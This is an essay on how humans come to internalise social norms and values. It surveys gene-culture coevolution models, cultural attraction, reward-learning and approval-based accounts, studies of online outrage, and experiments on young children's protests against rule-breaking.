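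In Gintis's model, a gene for internalising norms reduces its carrier's fitness by a fraction *u*, while a useful norm multiplies her fitness by 1 + *t*. The gene gives a net benefit if (1 + *t*)(1 − *u*) is greater than 1, as it is when *t* = 0.3 and *u* = 0.05, which give 1.235. But the gene has more difficulty spreading when it is rare. If one of the first carriers marries someone without the gene, each child has a 50% chance of inheriting it and, if so, a 50% chance of picking up the norm. Only one child in four gets both, so in a population where couples average two children, the product has to exceed 2 for the combination to spread. Gintis shows that this obstacle disappears if enough carriers marry one another, or if parents are good enough at passing the norm on.

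Once most people have the gene, they can also absorb norms that do them no good. In the basic model, an altruistic norm that lowers its holder's fitness by a fraction *s* survives as long as *s* is smaller than *γ*, the strength of social pressure from people outside the family. Gintis, following Herbert Simon, says that altruism "hitchhikes" on norms that benefit their holders. People can't easily refuse the harmful norms and keep the useful ones, because nothing marks which are which. In an earlier version of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Altruism*, he wrote that authority, not usefulness, explains which norms people internalise.

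A group could internalise a norm that harms everyone by the same route. Gintis relies on selection between groups to prevent this. He simulated 256 groups of 100 people and gave each group a norm that could help or hurt all its members. About a tenth of the people followed their group's norm at the start and more than 85% at the end. No group with a harmful norm survived. But Gintis himself cites accounts of societies with very damaging norms, so selection between real groups must be slower or weaker than in his simulation.

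Henrich (2004) also uses the joint evolution of culture and genes to explain why people care about those outside their families. Others doubt that the good of the group explains so much. In *Self-Interest and the Design of Rules*, Singh, Wrangham and Glowacki (2017) propose that rules largely reflect who has the power to enforce them. If a village reserves the best meat for old men, they would first ask how much power the old men have. Each explanation could be true of some norms, and neither requires that a norm suit the child who learns it.

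### The role of punishment

Gavrilets and Richerson (2017), in *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization*, let the strength of internalisation itself evolve. Their simulated people decide whether to contribute to a group project and whether to punish those who don't. Kido and Takezawa (2024), in *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity*, later rebuilt the model. In outline, each person maximises:

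*u* = (1 − *α*)*π* + *α*(*v*ₓ*x* + *v*ᵧ*y*)

Here *u* stands for the person's satisfaction rather than Gintis's cost, and *π* is her material payoff. *x* is 1 if she contributes, and *y* is 1 if she punishes. The two *v*s are the values of these acts under the group's norm. Genes set *α*, the weight she gives to the norm. Suppose contributing costs her 0.2 and its value under the norm is 0.5. With *α* = 0.2, contributing changes her satisfaction by −0.16 + 0.10, so she keeps her money. With *α* = 0.3, the change is −0.14 + 0.15, so she wants to contribute and does.

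Everyone starts with *α* close to zero. Gavrilets and Richerson found that it rises under a wide range of conditions, and much more easily when the norm is to punish free riders. A norm that only promotes contributions doesn't work well. Most people end up with an intermediate *α*, but in some runs a few become "oversocialized" and will make extreme sacrifices for the group, while others are unaffected by norms.

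Kido and Takezawa tried 121 combinations of the values a norm places on contributing and punishing, running each for 30,000 generations. Where the norm favoured punishment, *α* settled between about 0.2 and 0.4, and more than 80% of people contributed. But when they gave contributing the highest possible value and punishing a moderate one, only about 3% contributed, probably because people who internalized such a norm gave up resources to benefit those who hadn't, so selection kept removing the genes for internalizing it. Punishment works differently because it gives selfish people a reason to contribute too.

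They also added a second weight, for doing what others do. This weight didn't evolve by itself in the contribution game, but when they assumed that people were already somewhat conformist for other reasons, groups could also reach high cooperation through conformity. The conformist children in Boyd and Richerson's model may therefore have got their bias from problems unrelated to morality, such as working out which foods are safe.

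These models explain why a capacity to want what one's group prescribes could have evolved. They don't show that it did evolve this way, and they stipulate the wanting as a term in an equation. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* notes that Gavrilets and Richerson assume an ability to learn norms by reinforcement. If so, their model needs something like shard theory to explain that ability. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes goes further and argues that children learn much of the psychology of norms itself. *How we learn social norms* proposes three ways a person might internalise a norm but acknowledges that it remains unclear how the mind stores one.

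*Modelling social norms* presents a later model by Gavrilets in which a person's values can change during her life. Here *y* is how wrong she thinks it is to eat pork, from 0 to 1. After each occasion, *y* moves part of the way towards what she did herself, what her companions did and what an authority recommends. If *y* is 0.2, her own abstention from pork was 0.6, her companions' was 0.8 and her rabbi urges 1, then closing a tenth of each gap moves *y* to 0.2 + 0.04 + 0.06 + 0.08 = 0.38. The temporal-difference rule also closes part of a gap each time, but this step does not involve reward. She comes to disapprove of eating pork partly because she has been avoiding it, even if she only did so to keep the peace.

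### Copying or rebuilding

In the models so far, a norm passes from one mind to another. The anthropologist Dan Sperber and other supporters of cultural attraction theory think this rarely happens. A learner sees or hears only traces of what someone else thinks and has to reconstruct the rest from what she already knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to tasting a dal and cooking something similar at home, where an experienced cook of Indian food will come close without having seen the recipe. When many people's reconstructions drift towards the same result, Sperber calls that result an attractor. An attractor needn't be appealing, and the shared habits of thought behind it may be universal or local.

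This objection is most damaging to Richard Dawkins's 1976 theory of memes, which treats ideas as replicators that copy themselves faithfully, as genes do. Few researchers in cultural evolution now think that culture mostly works like this, and Henrich and Boyd meant their results on conformity to show that it doesn't have to.

Nettle uses the Price equation, a piece of bookkeeping from evolutionary biology, to show what else is at stake. Let *z* be a trait, such as how strictly someone keeps a food law on a scale from 0 to 10, and *w* the number of learners that person influences. The average change from one generation to the next is then:

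*w̄* Δ*z̄* = cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*)

A bar marks an average. The first term on the right is selection, which is positive if stricter people have more pupils. The second is transformation, the average difference between pupils and their teachers, counted once for each pupil. Suppose a strict elder (*z* = 8) has six pupils and a lax one (*z* = 4) has four. Selection alone would raise the average from 6 to 6.4. But if every pupil ends up one point laxer than their teacher, the average falls to 5.4, so the law gets looser even though the stricter elder has more influence.

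For genes, the second term is usually close to zero, so steady change suggests selection. In culture, it can easily be larger than the first. Nettle simulated 1,000 singers for 20 generations and produced nearly the same trend towards simple songs in three ways. In the first, learners preferred teachers with simple songs. In the second, they chose teachers at random but forgot the difficult parts. In the third, they preferred virtuosos but forgot so much that songs still became simpler. Experiments with real people also show change without selection. When each participant learns from the one before, no one has more successors than anyone else, so selection is impossible, but regular rhythms and grammatical patterns still emerge.

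If norms behave like songs, many of them may be shaped by what people easily remember, feel or infer. Some of those tendencies are innate, so *R* could affect a girl's values both through her own rewards and through the minds of everyone who retold the norm before it reached her. This could help explain why so many food taboos concern meat, though a taboo on pork alone would need a local attractor with its own history.

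Nettle also objects to calling culture an inheritance, because inheritance runs one way, from ancestor to descendant, while people influence one another back and forth. The standard models assume that a person acquires a trait once, after which others can copy it. Nettle thinks this suits the sounds of a native language, which children learn early and without debate, but doubts that it suits moral judgements and political preferences, which can change dramatically over a lifetime of argument. For example, a daughter who comes home from university with questions may change her father's mind about pork, but neither *d* nor *q* represents that kind of influence.

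This is a good reason to treat the two models as idealisations, but Nettle doesn't claim that it makes their results false. Lewens, in *Cultural Selection* (2024), wants to combine selection with attraction, and finds a precedent in Darwin. Darwin used natural selection to explain the first social instincts, and competition between tribes to explain why these extended beyond the family. But he explained later improvements in moral rules by language, experience and reasoning, as people noticed what made others better off and told one another. Any account in which norms merely spread or die out has to leave room for this, since some people keep a norm because they have thought about it.

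### Values as concepts in language

In 2023 Beren Millidge, a researcher with a background in neuroscience and machine learning, proposed an account of how culture could shape human motivation. He argues that human values are mainly linguistic concepts, which people learn by self-supervised prediction from what those around them say. His account draws on Byrnes and on shard theory, and he warns that many of its details are almost certainly wrong.

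Millidge agrees that innate rewards train behaviour directly when someone is hungry or cold. But a well-fed person in a rich country seldom gets such strong signals and still has to decide what to do. She can ask herself what she should do, and her world model gives an answer learned from her culture. She can then plan around that answer much as she would around any other prediction.

Concepts that people learn from talk acquire reward value through association. Parents and friends constantly use words such as "honest" and "kind" alongside "good", which already feels pleasant, and they praise people who live up to them. The brain's estimate of reward spreads from one concept to related ones. Millidge thinks this is how propaganda works, and why people who hold one political opinion often hold others that have no logical connection with it. If everyone a person trusts mentions two policies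 together, liking one leads that person to like the other. The cortex also sends signals back to the reward system. These signals can override a crude innate response, as when someone recognises that a frightening snake is only a photograph. Through them, a concept learned from talk could begin to train a person's behaviour.

Millidge's hypothesis would fill the gap left by the models of internalisation and explain why people often profess values they don't act on. The man who wants pork but abstains has a verbal value that hasn't changed his appetites. But Millidge offers this as a hypothesis that fits familiar facts, and much of it would fit Pope and Turner's account equally well. The dispute is over how much of the motivation comes from words and how much from older drives.

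One critic replied that the older drives are much more active than Millidge supposes. Evolution had to make people want status and sex as well as food, and people still want status and sex when they are well fed. Millidge agreed that status is directly rewarding, but answered that people get it by living up to whatever their society admires, so the same drive can lead people to become monks in one society and bankers in another.

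The critic's more worrying point was that the verbal part of the mind is the part most concerned with tracking social rules, so the values it expresses may be those that spread well, whether or not they are good for the person. For example, someone who feels compassion may encounter a movement that offers a theory of how to help, and come to believe that the best way to help is to recruit for the movement. Millidge didn't think this was necessarily bad, since any goal that comes from outside has to draw on a motive the person already has.

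Describing ideas as using people can mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the spread of a scientific theory can be described as a struggle among selfish memes or as scientists choosing the theory that predicts best, and both descriptions fit the same facts. The important question is why people pass an idea on. The critic's complaint is much weaker if the recruit would still endorse the movement after learning how it recruited her. If she wouldn't, what she says she values is a poor guide to what she wants.

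### Better training data or a second search

Pope and Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, disagree about what kind of process culture is. Pope sees it mainly as a channel that gives each generation better training data than the last.

Pope's estimate that culture gathers information about 100,000 times faster than genes is only a rough measure of speed. He means it to be conservative, but he guesses what share of its learning each generation passes on, and he treats one update in a brain as worth at least as much as one genetic update to a whole species. The estimate also doesn't show which lessons survive.

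Kulveit doubts that humans were the first species to pass on information without genes. Other animals do so through imitation, parental teaching, chemical signals and lasting changes to their surroundings, such as beaver dams. Monkeys have mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey acts and when it sees another do the same, and Kulveit takes these as a sign that evolution had already strongly favored copying. If passing on more information were so valuable, other species should have done it long ago. He suggests instead that, at some point, ideas began to produce more than one copy of themselves on average, which started a second evolutionary search alongside the genetic one.

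He illustrates the difference with an imaginary world in which anyone who repeats a particular string of 128 bits can cast a useful spell. Our ancestors in that world might have been able to copy the string for a million years before anyone discovered it, and being able to transmit more information would have made no difference.

Commenters defended Pope by arguing that none of the animal channels can carry general knowledge without symbolic language. Kulveit replied that this supported his view, since language is the kind of discovery that might arrive suddenly and make the rest possible. Another commenter contrasted modern humans, whose technology has kept accelerating, with Neanderthals, whose stone tools, by that account, barely changed in half a million years. Either a wider channel or a new kind of search would produce such a large difference between the species, and nobody in the exchange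 had evidence that could distinguish between the two explanations.

The disagreement matters more for values than for toolmaking. People soon stop copying a bow that doesn't shoot, so the designs that spread will mostly be ones that people have reason to want. Norms aren't tested as regularly. If culture mainly transmits norms, a child's norms should roughly reflect what earlier people learned and chose to teach. If culture also selects among norms, the child will have some only because they tend to persist. A norm could survive for centuries even if most of its followers privately disliked it, as long as each expected the others to punish anyone who broke it.

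## Learning norms through approval and punishment

A norm can survive on the threat of punishment alone, but people who follow it only for that reason will break it when they think nobody can find out. The girl who refuses pork first learned from her father's frowns and smiles, and her aversion now persists even in a city where nobody knows her. One explanation is that other people's reactions act as rewards. If so, the people who uphold a norm also supply much of the reward that shapes a child's values, and something like shard theory could explain how she comes to want to follow the norm.

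### How praise becomes rewarding

The words "good girl" mean nothing to a newborn, but under the prediction-error rule they can become rewarding by predicting something that is already rewarding. Suppose a girl's father says them just before every hug, a hug has a reward value of 1, and each hug closes a fifth of the gap between the reward she expects after the words and the reward she gets. Her estimate rises from 0 to 0.2 after the first hug, 0.36 after the second and about 0.89 after the tenth.

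Now she pushes away a slice of ham, and her father unexpectedly says "good girl". With the discount of 0.9 used earlier, the error is 0.9 × 0.89 − 0, or about 0.8, although nobody has hugged her yet. This error strengthens whatever thoughts she was having when she pushed the ham away. Once she fully expects praise for refusing ham, further praise produces no error, so she learns nothing new from it. Silence from her father would then produce an error of about −0.8.

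The rule also implies that praise loses its value when rewards stop following it. If the hugs stop but the praise continues, her estimate falls to about 0.1 after ten more repetitions. Adults don't seem to lose interest in praise nearly so fast. This may be because approval keeps predicting good things for most people, such as help, company and work, or because it is rewarding from birth.

A learned reinforcer can keep working for a while after the reward that created it has lost its appeal. Rigoli and Lennon (2025), in *Cultural Incentive Learning*, describe an experiment in which rats saw a visual cue before they received sugar water. The experimenters then gave them the sugar with lithium chloride, which causes sickness and so spoils the sugar's appeal. The rats still pressed a lever repeatedly when it produced only the cue.

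These rats kept working for a cue after the thing it predicted had lost its appeal, unlike the salt-deprived rats, which changed their attitude to the sprayer at once. A running forecast of reward would produce this behaviour, because nothing bad had ever followed the cue. Similarly, a woman might keep wanting her father's approval long after she has stopped depending on him for food and comfort.

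### Social reinforcement in cultural evolution

Researchers in the tradition of Boyd, Richerson and Henrich have written little about reinforcement. An article in Biology and Philosophy suggests that this is because they usually think of reinforcement as something an individual learns from alone, which can be dangerous or slow. Someone who finds out which mushrooms are poisonous by eating them may die. A farmer who learns from failed harvests can waste years and still not know whether the seed, the soil or the weather caused the failures.

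Learning from approval and disapproval avoids much of this danger and delay. A scolding upsets a child but doesn't kill her, and an experienced farmer can grumble at a bad technique while the beginner is still using it. Boyd and Richerson's models imply that evolution favours safer and quicker ways of learning, so it should have favoured people who respond to approval. The article adds that approval has consequences of its own. Foragers who often move camp can't carry much, so a good reputation may be the most valuable thing they have.

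Both arguments seem to assume what they are meant to explain. A good reputation is valuable only where people already have standards, and a learner should take a farmer's grumbling seriously only if the farmer isn't trying to mislead her. To address this, the article uses the philosopher Kim Sterelny's account of early group hunting, which he thinks began as long as 1.8 million years ago. Everyone who took part was present when the hunters divided the meat, so they could all see who took too much, and weapons made it dangerous to be a bully. Parents in such a group would want their children to share fairly, since a greedy child could grow into an adult whom the others excluded or attacked. The parents' approval would therefore be a fairly reliable guide to what was good for the child.

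The article presents this only as an account of how norms could have started. It uses "norm" to mean a regularity in behaviour, which is easier to explain than a rule that people think they ought to follow. But the argument removes one reason for leaving reinforcement out of accounts of cultural evolution. It also makes the explanation of norms less dependent on special adaptations for culture, such as the genes for internalising norms in Gintis's model.

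Approval can also transmit norms that have no such practical benefit. The girl's father can praise her for leaving a poisonous mushroom alone and for leaving the ham alone, and her reward circuitry will respond to both in much the same way. The article applies the idea to divination, which social reinforcement could help spread and sustain. Because social reinforcement could plausibly transmit almost any norm, it can't explain why a society has one norm rather than another.

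### Cultural incentive learning

Rigoli and Lennon try to connect the psychology of reward with differences between cultures more systematically. They separate a person's beliefs about means from what she values as an end. A child may believe that opening the fridge will lead to chocolate with a probability of 0.9, and may value chocolate at 10. If finding no chocolate is worth 0, opening the fridge is worth 9 to her. Teaching her that the chocolate is in the cupboard changes her beliefs about means, but Rigoli and Lennon are interested in what changes how much she values chocolate itself.

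Some ends are innate in their framework, including food, relief from pain and certain social and cognitive motives. People acquire the rest in three ways:

- **Direct conditioned reinforcement.** Something neutral gains value because it has come before an innate reward or punishment in the person's own experience, like the rats' cue.
- **Vicarious conditioned reinforcement.** The person sees this happen to someone else. In one study, some children did a task and saw a visual cue followed by a reward, while others only watched this happen to their peers. Later, both groups were more likely than a control group to do something that produced the cue, even without the reward.
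- **Imitative incentive learning.** The person works out what someone else is after and starts to want it too. Children aged three to five at first didn't try any harder for a plastic disc. After they had seen other children receive discs, getting one improved their performance.

Rigoli and Lennon's main example is the French serf of the High Middle Ages. The lord ran the local court and took part of the harvest, so a serf who disobeyed could expect to be punished. Serfs came to value obedience by being punished themselves, seeing or hearing about others being punished, and seeing other people obey. Rigoli and Lennon count tales and rumours as vicarious experience, so *Little Red Riding Hood* could teach a child to value shrewdness.

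Their most interesting claim is that when the structure of society changes, reinforcement pushes values towards the new conditions while imitation holds them back. If the lord loses his court, disobedience no longer brings punishment, so direct reinforcement begins to weaken the value people place on obedience. But a child in the village still sees her parents and neighbours bow to the lord, and imitation leads her to value what they value. Rigoli and Lennon argue that this keeps the change from being too abrupt and helps the group to go on cooperating.

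This would explain why values often lag behind circumstances. But imitation may not always slow change. Rigoli and Lennon note that people prefer to imitate those who are skilled, high-status or similar to themselves. If the richest family in the village stops bowing, this preference could spread disobedience faster than personal experience would.

The serf example also assumes that obedience becomes an end in itself. A serf who obeys because he fears the court may value obedience only as a means of avoiding punishment. The rats provide evidence that a means can become an end, since they worked for the cue itself. But a flash of light in a laboratory is very different from obedience to authority, and Rigoli and Lennon's list of a serf's values is hypothetical. Their framework could be tested when a society changes, for example by checking whether the people who have experienced the new conditions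 themselves are the first to change their values.

### Approval Reward

In 2025 Byrnes proposed that people have an innate drive, which he calls Approval Reward, and so don't have to learn to enjoy approval from its connection with hugs. The drive produces pleasure when a person's friends or idols seem to feel good about her or what she is doing, and displeasure when they seem to feel bad. He attributes it to a circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem that also produces compassion and spite. The circuit responds most strongly to people whom the brain has marked as friends and as important, so a girl can be devastated by a frown from her father but amused by the same frown from a rival.

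Turner's argument about the fear of death seems to rule out an innate drive to be admired, because genes can't specify where a child's brain will store the idea of being admired. Byrnes's answer resembles Pope's account of the salt. The drive starts with signals that an innate circuit can detect when people are face to face. It then spreads to situations that the brain represents in a similar way, partly because "I am happy" and "you are happy" share a concept. This is how praise from strangers on an internet forum can be rewarding even though nobody sees anyone's face. Byrnes doesn't think this would work for an arbitrary concept such as genetic fitness.

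Byrnes argues that because the drive spreads in this way, imagining approval is rewarding too. Imagined approval is less rewarding than real approval, but it's available at any moment, and he wouldn't be surprised if some people imagined it 10,000 times a day. He calls this feeling pride. A teenager whose friends like baggy jeans feels a little pride when she puts hers on, and again when she mocks a stranger in tight ones. She may not notice that she is picturing her friends' reaction.

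This lets Byrnes explain how people come to endorse some of their motives and disown others. Suppose someone likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If her friends admire walkers and find reading embarrassing, she'll probably see the walk as what she really wants and the book as an addiction. If her friends were bookish, she would see her restlessness as the problem. Thoughts about herself tend to bring to mind how others see her, so they feel good when they involve something others admire. Pope had suggested that feedback from other people helps separate values in the narrow sense from other preferences, and Byrnes describes how this could happen.

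It also helps explain why the woman refuses bacon when she is alone. Byrnes compares cases like hers to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside. Knowing that the spider can't get out doesn't immediately remove the anxiety, just as knowing that nobody will find out doesn't immediately stop people from feeling bad about imagined disapproval. He expects the effect to be small in some cases, and gives reasons why people will often break norms when they're confident they won't be caught.

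Whether such a person has internalised the norm depends on the definition, and Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* quotes several. Gintis includes norms that people enforce on themselves through shame and guilt, which would cover a woman who abstains because imagined frowns are unpleasant. Gavrilets and Richerson require that people follow the norm as an end in itself and not just to avoid social sanctions. Her motive is somewhere between those two.

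Approval Reward fits much of what the cultural models assume. Byrnes says thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds because they care whose approval they get, which looks like prestige bias. This selectivity also means that parents control only part of the approval that matters to a child. But Byrnes admits that the neuron groups he proposes are hypothetical, and everything above would also be true if approval were a learned reinforcer very well backed by other rewards. Studies of people who grew up with little connection between approval and care might help distinguish the two explanations.

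### Why people punish others

One reader pointed out that Approval Reward is better at explaining why people follow norms than why they enforce them. If people approve of honesty, being honest earns approval. Punishing a liar earns approval only if onlookers take the punishment as a sign that the punisher values honesty, and they would have no reason to take it that way if they had never seen anyone punish a liar. Approval could keep enforcement going, but something else must have started it. Sympathy for the victims might be enough to start it where lying hurts someone, but it doesn't explain why people punish harmless offences, such as wearing the wrong clothes.

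Byrnes replied with a story in two steps. In the first, two sisters, Alice and Beth, have to share a takeaway. Alice wants pizza and Beth argues for sushi, which makes Alice's evening worse. Alice starts to see Beth as a bit of an enemy and gets angry with her, and this anger doesn't depend on any norm. In the second step, everyone sees quarrels like this and learns that when people think an action is bad, they get angry at whoever does it.

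In the second step, people use that pattern as a signal. Carol admires Doris, and Doris likes baggy jeans. If Carol scolds Ella for wearing tight ones, Doris will infer that Carol strongly prefers baggy jeans. Carol expects this and finds the thought rewarding. She may even work herself up into real anger.

The reader found this plausible, provided Byrnes could explain how a brain comes to treat a friend as an enemy, which he admitted he hadn't worked out in detail. The gap matters because Gavrilets and Richerson found that the internalisation of norms evolves much more easily when the norm is to punish free riders. If Byrnes is right, some of this punishment requires little sacrifice from the punisher, because a person who scolds others in front of her friends wins their approval.

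### Outrage on Twitter

Social media makes approval unusually easy to study because the platform counts it. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) analysed 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 Twitter users. Half of the users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court and tended to be politically engaged. The others had tweeted about a passenger United Airlines had forcibly removed from a plane. The researchers identified tweets expressing moral outrage with a program they had trained on 26,000 labelled tweets.

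Twitter users who received more likes and shares for outrage on one day expressed slightly more of it on the next day they tweeted. Someone who usually got five likes or shares per tweet, and then got ten for an outraged one, would express about 2–3% more outrage. This estimate adjusts for how much the person tweeted, how many followers they had and how much feedback their other tweets received. The effect was even smaller for users with long histories on Twitter, so compounding 2% a day over several years would greatly exaggerate the cumulative effect.

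Brady and colleagues also tested the prediction-error rule by comparing each day's feedback with the previous week's average. Better feedback than usual preceded more outrage in both groups. Worse feedback than usual preceded less outrage among the Kavanaugh users, but had no reliable effect among the United users. The researchers suggest that people notice a like more easily than the absence of one.

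Norms also mattered. Users whose contacts had more extreme political views expressed more outrage, even after adjusting for the users' own views, and responded less to likes. The coefficient for feedback averaged 0.03 in the Kavanaugh group and fell by 0.02 for each additional unit of extremity in the user's network. In the United group, it averaged 0.02 and fell by 0.05. The researchers used extremity as a stand-in for the contacts' outrage because measuring outrage in the tweets of more than 27 million contacts was impractical.

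Angry people may simply choose angry friends, so they then ran two experiments with 120 people each. In the first, participants scrolled through 12 tweets from an imaginary new network. For one group, three quarters of the tweets expressed outrage, and for the other none did. Participants then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one, and the outraged tweets earned more likes on average.

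On the first choice, before anyone had received a like, the odds were about five to one in favour of outrage in the outrage group and 1.7 to one against it in the neutral group. Likes then pushed both groups towards outrage, but the increase was steeper in the neutral group (an odds ratio of 1.10, compared with 1.04 in the outrage group). In the second experiment, each group got more likes for following its own norm, and the outrage group again learned less from the likes.

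The results make it hard to treat norms and reward as rival influences. Suppose a like is worth 1. A newcomer who expects outrage to earn 0.2 gets a prediction error of 0.8 from the first like, while one who has seen what people in the network like and expects 0.8 gets an error of only 0.2. People who know the norm therefore learn less from reward. The experiments also don't completely separate the two influences, because the outraged tweets in the feed had more likes than the neutral ones. Participants had seen others get rewarded, which Rigoli and Lennon would call vicarious reinforcement.

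The four studies show more about what people post than about what they value. The experimenters told participants to try to get likes, so choosing outrage was a way to get them, and none of the studies measured whether anyone felt angrier. Someone could learn to express outrage without feeling it. Newsfeed algorithms also shape the rewards, because they determine how many people see a post. A company that promotes whatever keeps users engaged can therefore reinforce outrage unintentionally.

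### Praise as a message

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues show that people use praise to communicate rather than to reinforce behavior. They asked participants to train virtual dogs to walk along a path to a house without stepping on the flowerbeds. After each step, a participant could give the dog anything from an electric shock, through scolding and praise, to a few treats.

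Suppose a trainer gives a dog a biscuit for every step towards the house and does nothing when it steps back. A dog trying to work out what the trainer wants will soon reach the house, but one trying to get as many biscuits as possible will do better by walking back and forth on the path forever. Computer scientists call this a positive reward cycle. A trainer who uses biscuits as incentives should avoid creating one, either by giving biscuits only at the door or by punishing backward steps enough to cancel the gain.

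In the first experiment, 36 of 39 participants created at least one such cycle. In another, a dog did the task perfectly for seven days in a row, and participants reduced their rewards for steps along the way but never to zero. The most informative experiments used learners that responded to feedback in real time. Some were programmed to maximise reward, and others to treat feedback as evidence about what the trainer wanted. The reward-maximising learners tended to stay on the path and collect praise without finishing. Participants didn't cut their rewards for these learners any more than for the others, and they behaved similarly when the learner was a virtual four-year-old boy.

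The behaviour wasn't always sensible as communication either. In the first experiment, 16 participants fell into a group that tended to reward any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction. Because these findings are about teachers, they leave open how children learn from praise. People may use praise to communicate while children's brains also treat it as reward.

In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue that learners treat praise and punishment as messages, and that they benefit from doing so. Their example is a father who praises his daughter for sharing her toys. If praise works only as a reward, she should stop sharing once he's no longer there to give it. If she takes it as information, she may conclude that sharing leads to something she already wants, such as friends, and keep doing it. Or she may infer that her father finds sharing good in itself and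 come to find it good too, which Ho and colleagues call a "reward update". A girl with that value would look for new ways to share that nobody had praised.

The argument from persistence is weaker than it looks, since the rats kept working for their cue and Byrnes's drive can respond to imagined praise. The argument from generalisation is better. A girl who has seen her father frown at ham can conclude that he wouldn't want her to eat bacon or a biscuit made with lard, though these don't look or taste much like ham. To do this, she needs to understand what he objected to, and she can't learn that from a signal that merely strengthens whatever she was thinking.

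People seem to think about punishment in the same way. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it conveys the message. These expectations may be wrong, but they fit poorly with the view that punishment is simply an incentive.

Understanding a parent's message doesn't remove the need for reward. A girl who understands that her father disapproves of pork has learned a fact about him, which she could use to annoy him. Something must also make her care about doing what he thinks is right, and the wish for approval is an obvious candidate. She would then learn the norm from his message and follow it because his approval is rewarding.

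### The sense of should

Theriault, Young and Barrett (2021), in *The sense of should*, question whether people must want approval in order to follow norms. Someone who suppresses a cough in a quiet hallway, or waits until the end of a lecture to go to the toilet, usually does so because she feels that she should, not because she hopes anyone will admire her. They define this feeling as an obligation to do what others expect, distinct from seeking a good reputation and from acting on a personal moral value.

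Theriault and colleagues base their explanation on the brain's energy use. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, some of it to learn from surprises. Other people make up a large part of anyone's surroundings, and they become harder to predict when that person does something they didn't expect. A woman who stands on her chair in the middle of a lecture, for example, doesn't know what the audience will do next. If she behaves as they expect, their behaviour stays predictable and she uses less energy working it out. They argue that people learn this and come to feel anxious at the prospect of violating expectations.

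A shard theorist might answer that relief from anxiety is a reward like any other, so this account only adds another signal for the reward circuitry. That may be right about the learning process, but the accounts still disagree about what people are sensitive to. Suppose a man known for his bad temper decides to be kind to his colleagues. They are delighted, so Approval Reward should make the change pleasant for him from the start. But they are also astonished, and if Theriault and colleagues are right, he should feel uneasy until they get used to it. Strangers offer another test, since Byrnes's drive is strongest for friends and idols, whereas a person has to predict the behavior of anyone nearby.

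The sense of should doesn't by itself explain why someone would defy everyone around her. Theriault and colleagues deliberately leave out cases such as telling a painful truth that nobody expects or wants to hear, which they attribute to internalised personal values. Theriault-Brown's later popular article, *Our brains use morality to save energy*, extends the idea to moral feelings and even to people who die for a cause. In this version, moral rules make a person's behaviour predictable to herself as well as to others. The woman alone in a foreign city would then refuse the bacon partly because she has always been someone who doesn't eat it, whether or not she pictures her father's face.

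## Learning norms by watching and being told

Children also pick up norms when nobody reacts to what they do. A girl might see her uncle pour water over his hands before he breaks the bread. Nobody asks her to do the same or praises her for doing so. If she tells her little brother a week later that he has to rinse his hands before he breaks the bread, she has learned a rule without being rewarded for following it.

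Cases like this are the hardest for an account based on reward alone. A reward theorist might look for a hidden reward, such as pleasure in matching what an adult did, or might concede that the girl learned the rule by watching and argue that reward only explains why she cares about it. The second reply is plausible only if children can know a norm without yet valuing it.

### Children who correct a puppet

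Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, taught simple games to 24 three-year-olds and 24 two-year-olds. In a game called "daxing", an experimenter used a bat to push a block across a board and into a gutter. She also tipped the board so that the block slid in, but treated this as a mistake. After the child took a turn, a puppet called Max announced that he was going to dax, then tipped the board. In the control condition, the experimenter presented both actions as equally good, and Max said only that he would show the child something. A child who only disliked tipping would have objected in both conditions.

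The researchers distinguished commands such as "Take the stick!" from protests in normative language, such as "No! It does not go like this!" Three-year-olds used more normative language when tipping was a mistake. Two-year-olds didn't, but both ages protested more when tipping was a mistake if commands are also counted as protests.

In a second experiment, 24 more three-year-olds all learned a game, and then Max used the pieces for something ordinary, such as building with blocks. He announced either that he would dax too or that he would rather build, and nothing else varied. Once the children's general readiness to protest is set aside, the announcement accounted for about 70% of the variation in how much they protested. It accounted for 23% among 24 two-year-olds, who had easier games.

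An adult had named the game for these children and shown them how to play it. Later studies removed this guidance. *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language* (Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello, 2011) found that children could infer norms without being taught and without hearing words like "right" and "wrong". In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (Schmidt, Butler and colleagues, 2016), three-year-olds saw an adult do something once, with nothing in the adult's words or behaviour to suggest a rule. The children, whom the researchers call "promiscuous normativists", still inferred a rule and enforced it when someone else acted differently.

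*Eighteen-Month-Old Infants Correct Non-Conforming Actions by Others* (Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello, 2019) reports that even 18-month-olds who had been taught a simple game-like action corrected people who did it differently.

Children also copy steps that serve no purpose, which psychologists call overimitation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) notes that they do this even when they recognise that a step is superfluous, whereas chimpanzees tend to skip such steps. A 2012 study by Ben Kenward suggests that children think people ought to perform these steps, rather than mistaking them for part of what makes the task work. In the study, 48 children aged three and five watched an adult perform tasks that included an unnecessary action. When a puppet left the action out, most of the children protested, even if they had already seen it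 reach the goal without the action.

### Whether protest shows that a child values the norm

A child's protest could show that she knows a rule without showing that she cares about it, just as someone who finds chess boring can still point out an illegal move. *Developing an understanding of social norms and games* argues that the rules that define a game are not social norms, so the studies provide only limited evidence about how children come to understand norms. If Max promises to dax but builds a tower instead, he isn't daxing at all. But a boy who eats ham at dinner is still eating dinner, and his family objects to how he does it.

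The control conditions show that three-year-olds know which actions count as mistakes, but they don't show how much the children care about those mistakes. Before the games, each child watched Max make three practical mistakes, such as forgetting a tool, partly to teach the child that it was fine to step in. Children who stepped in more often at this stage also protested more during the games, with a correlation of 0.46. Some children may therefore have stayed silent because they were shy, even though they noticed the mistake, and others may have protested because they enjoyed correcting a puppet.

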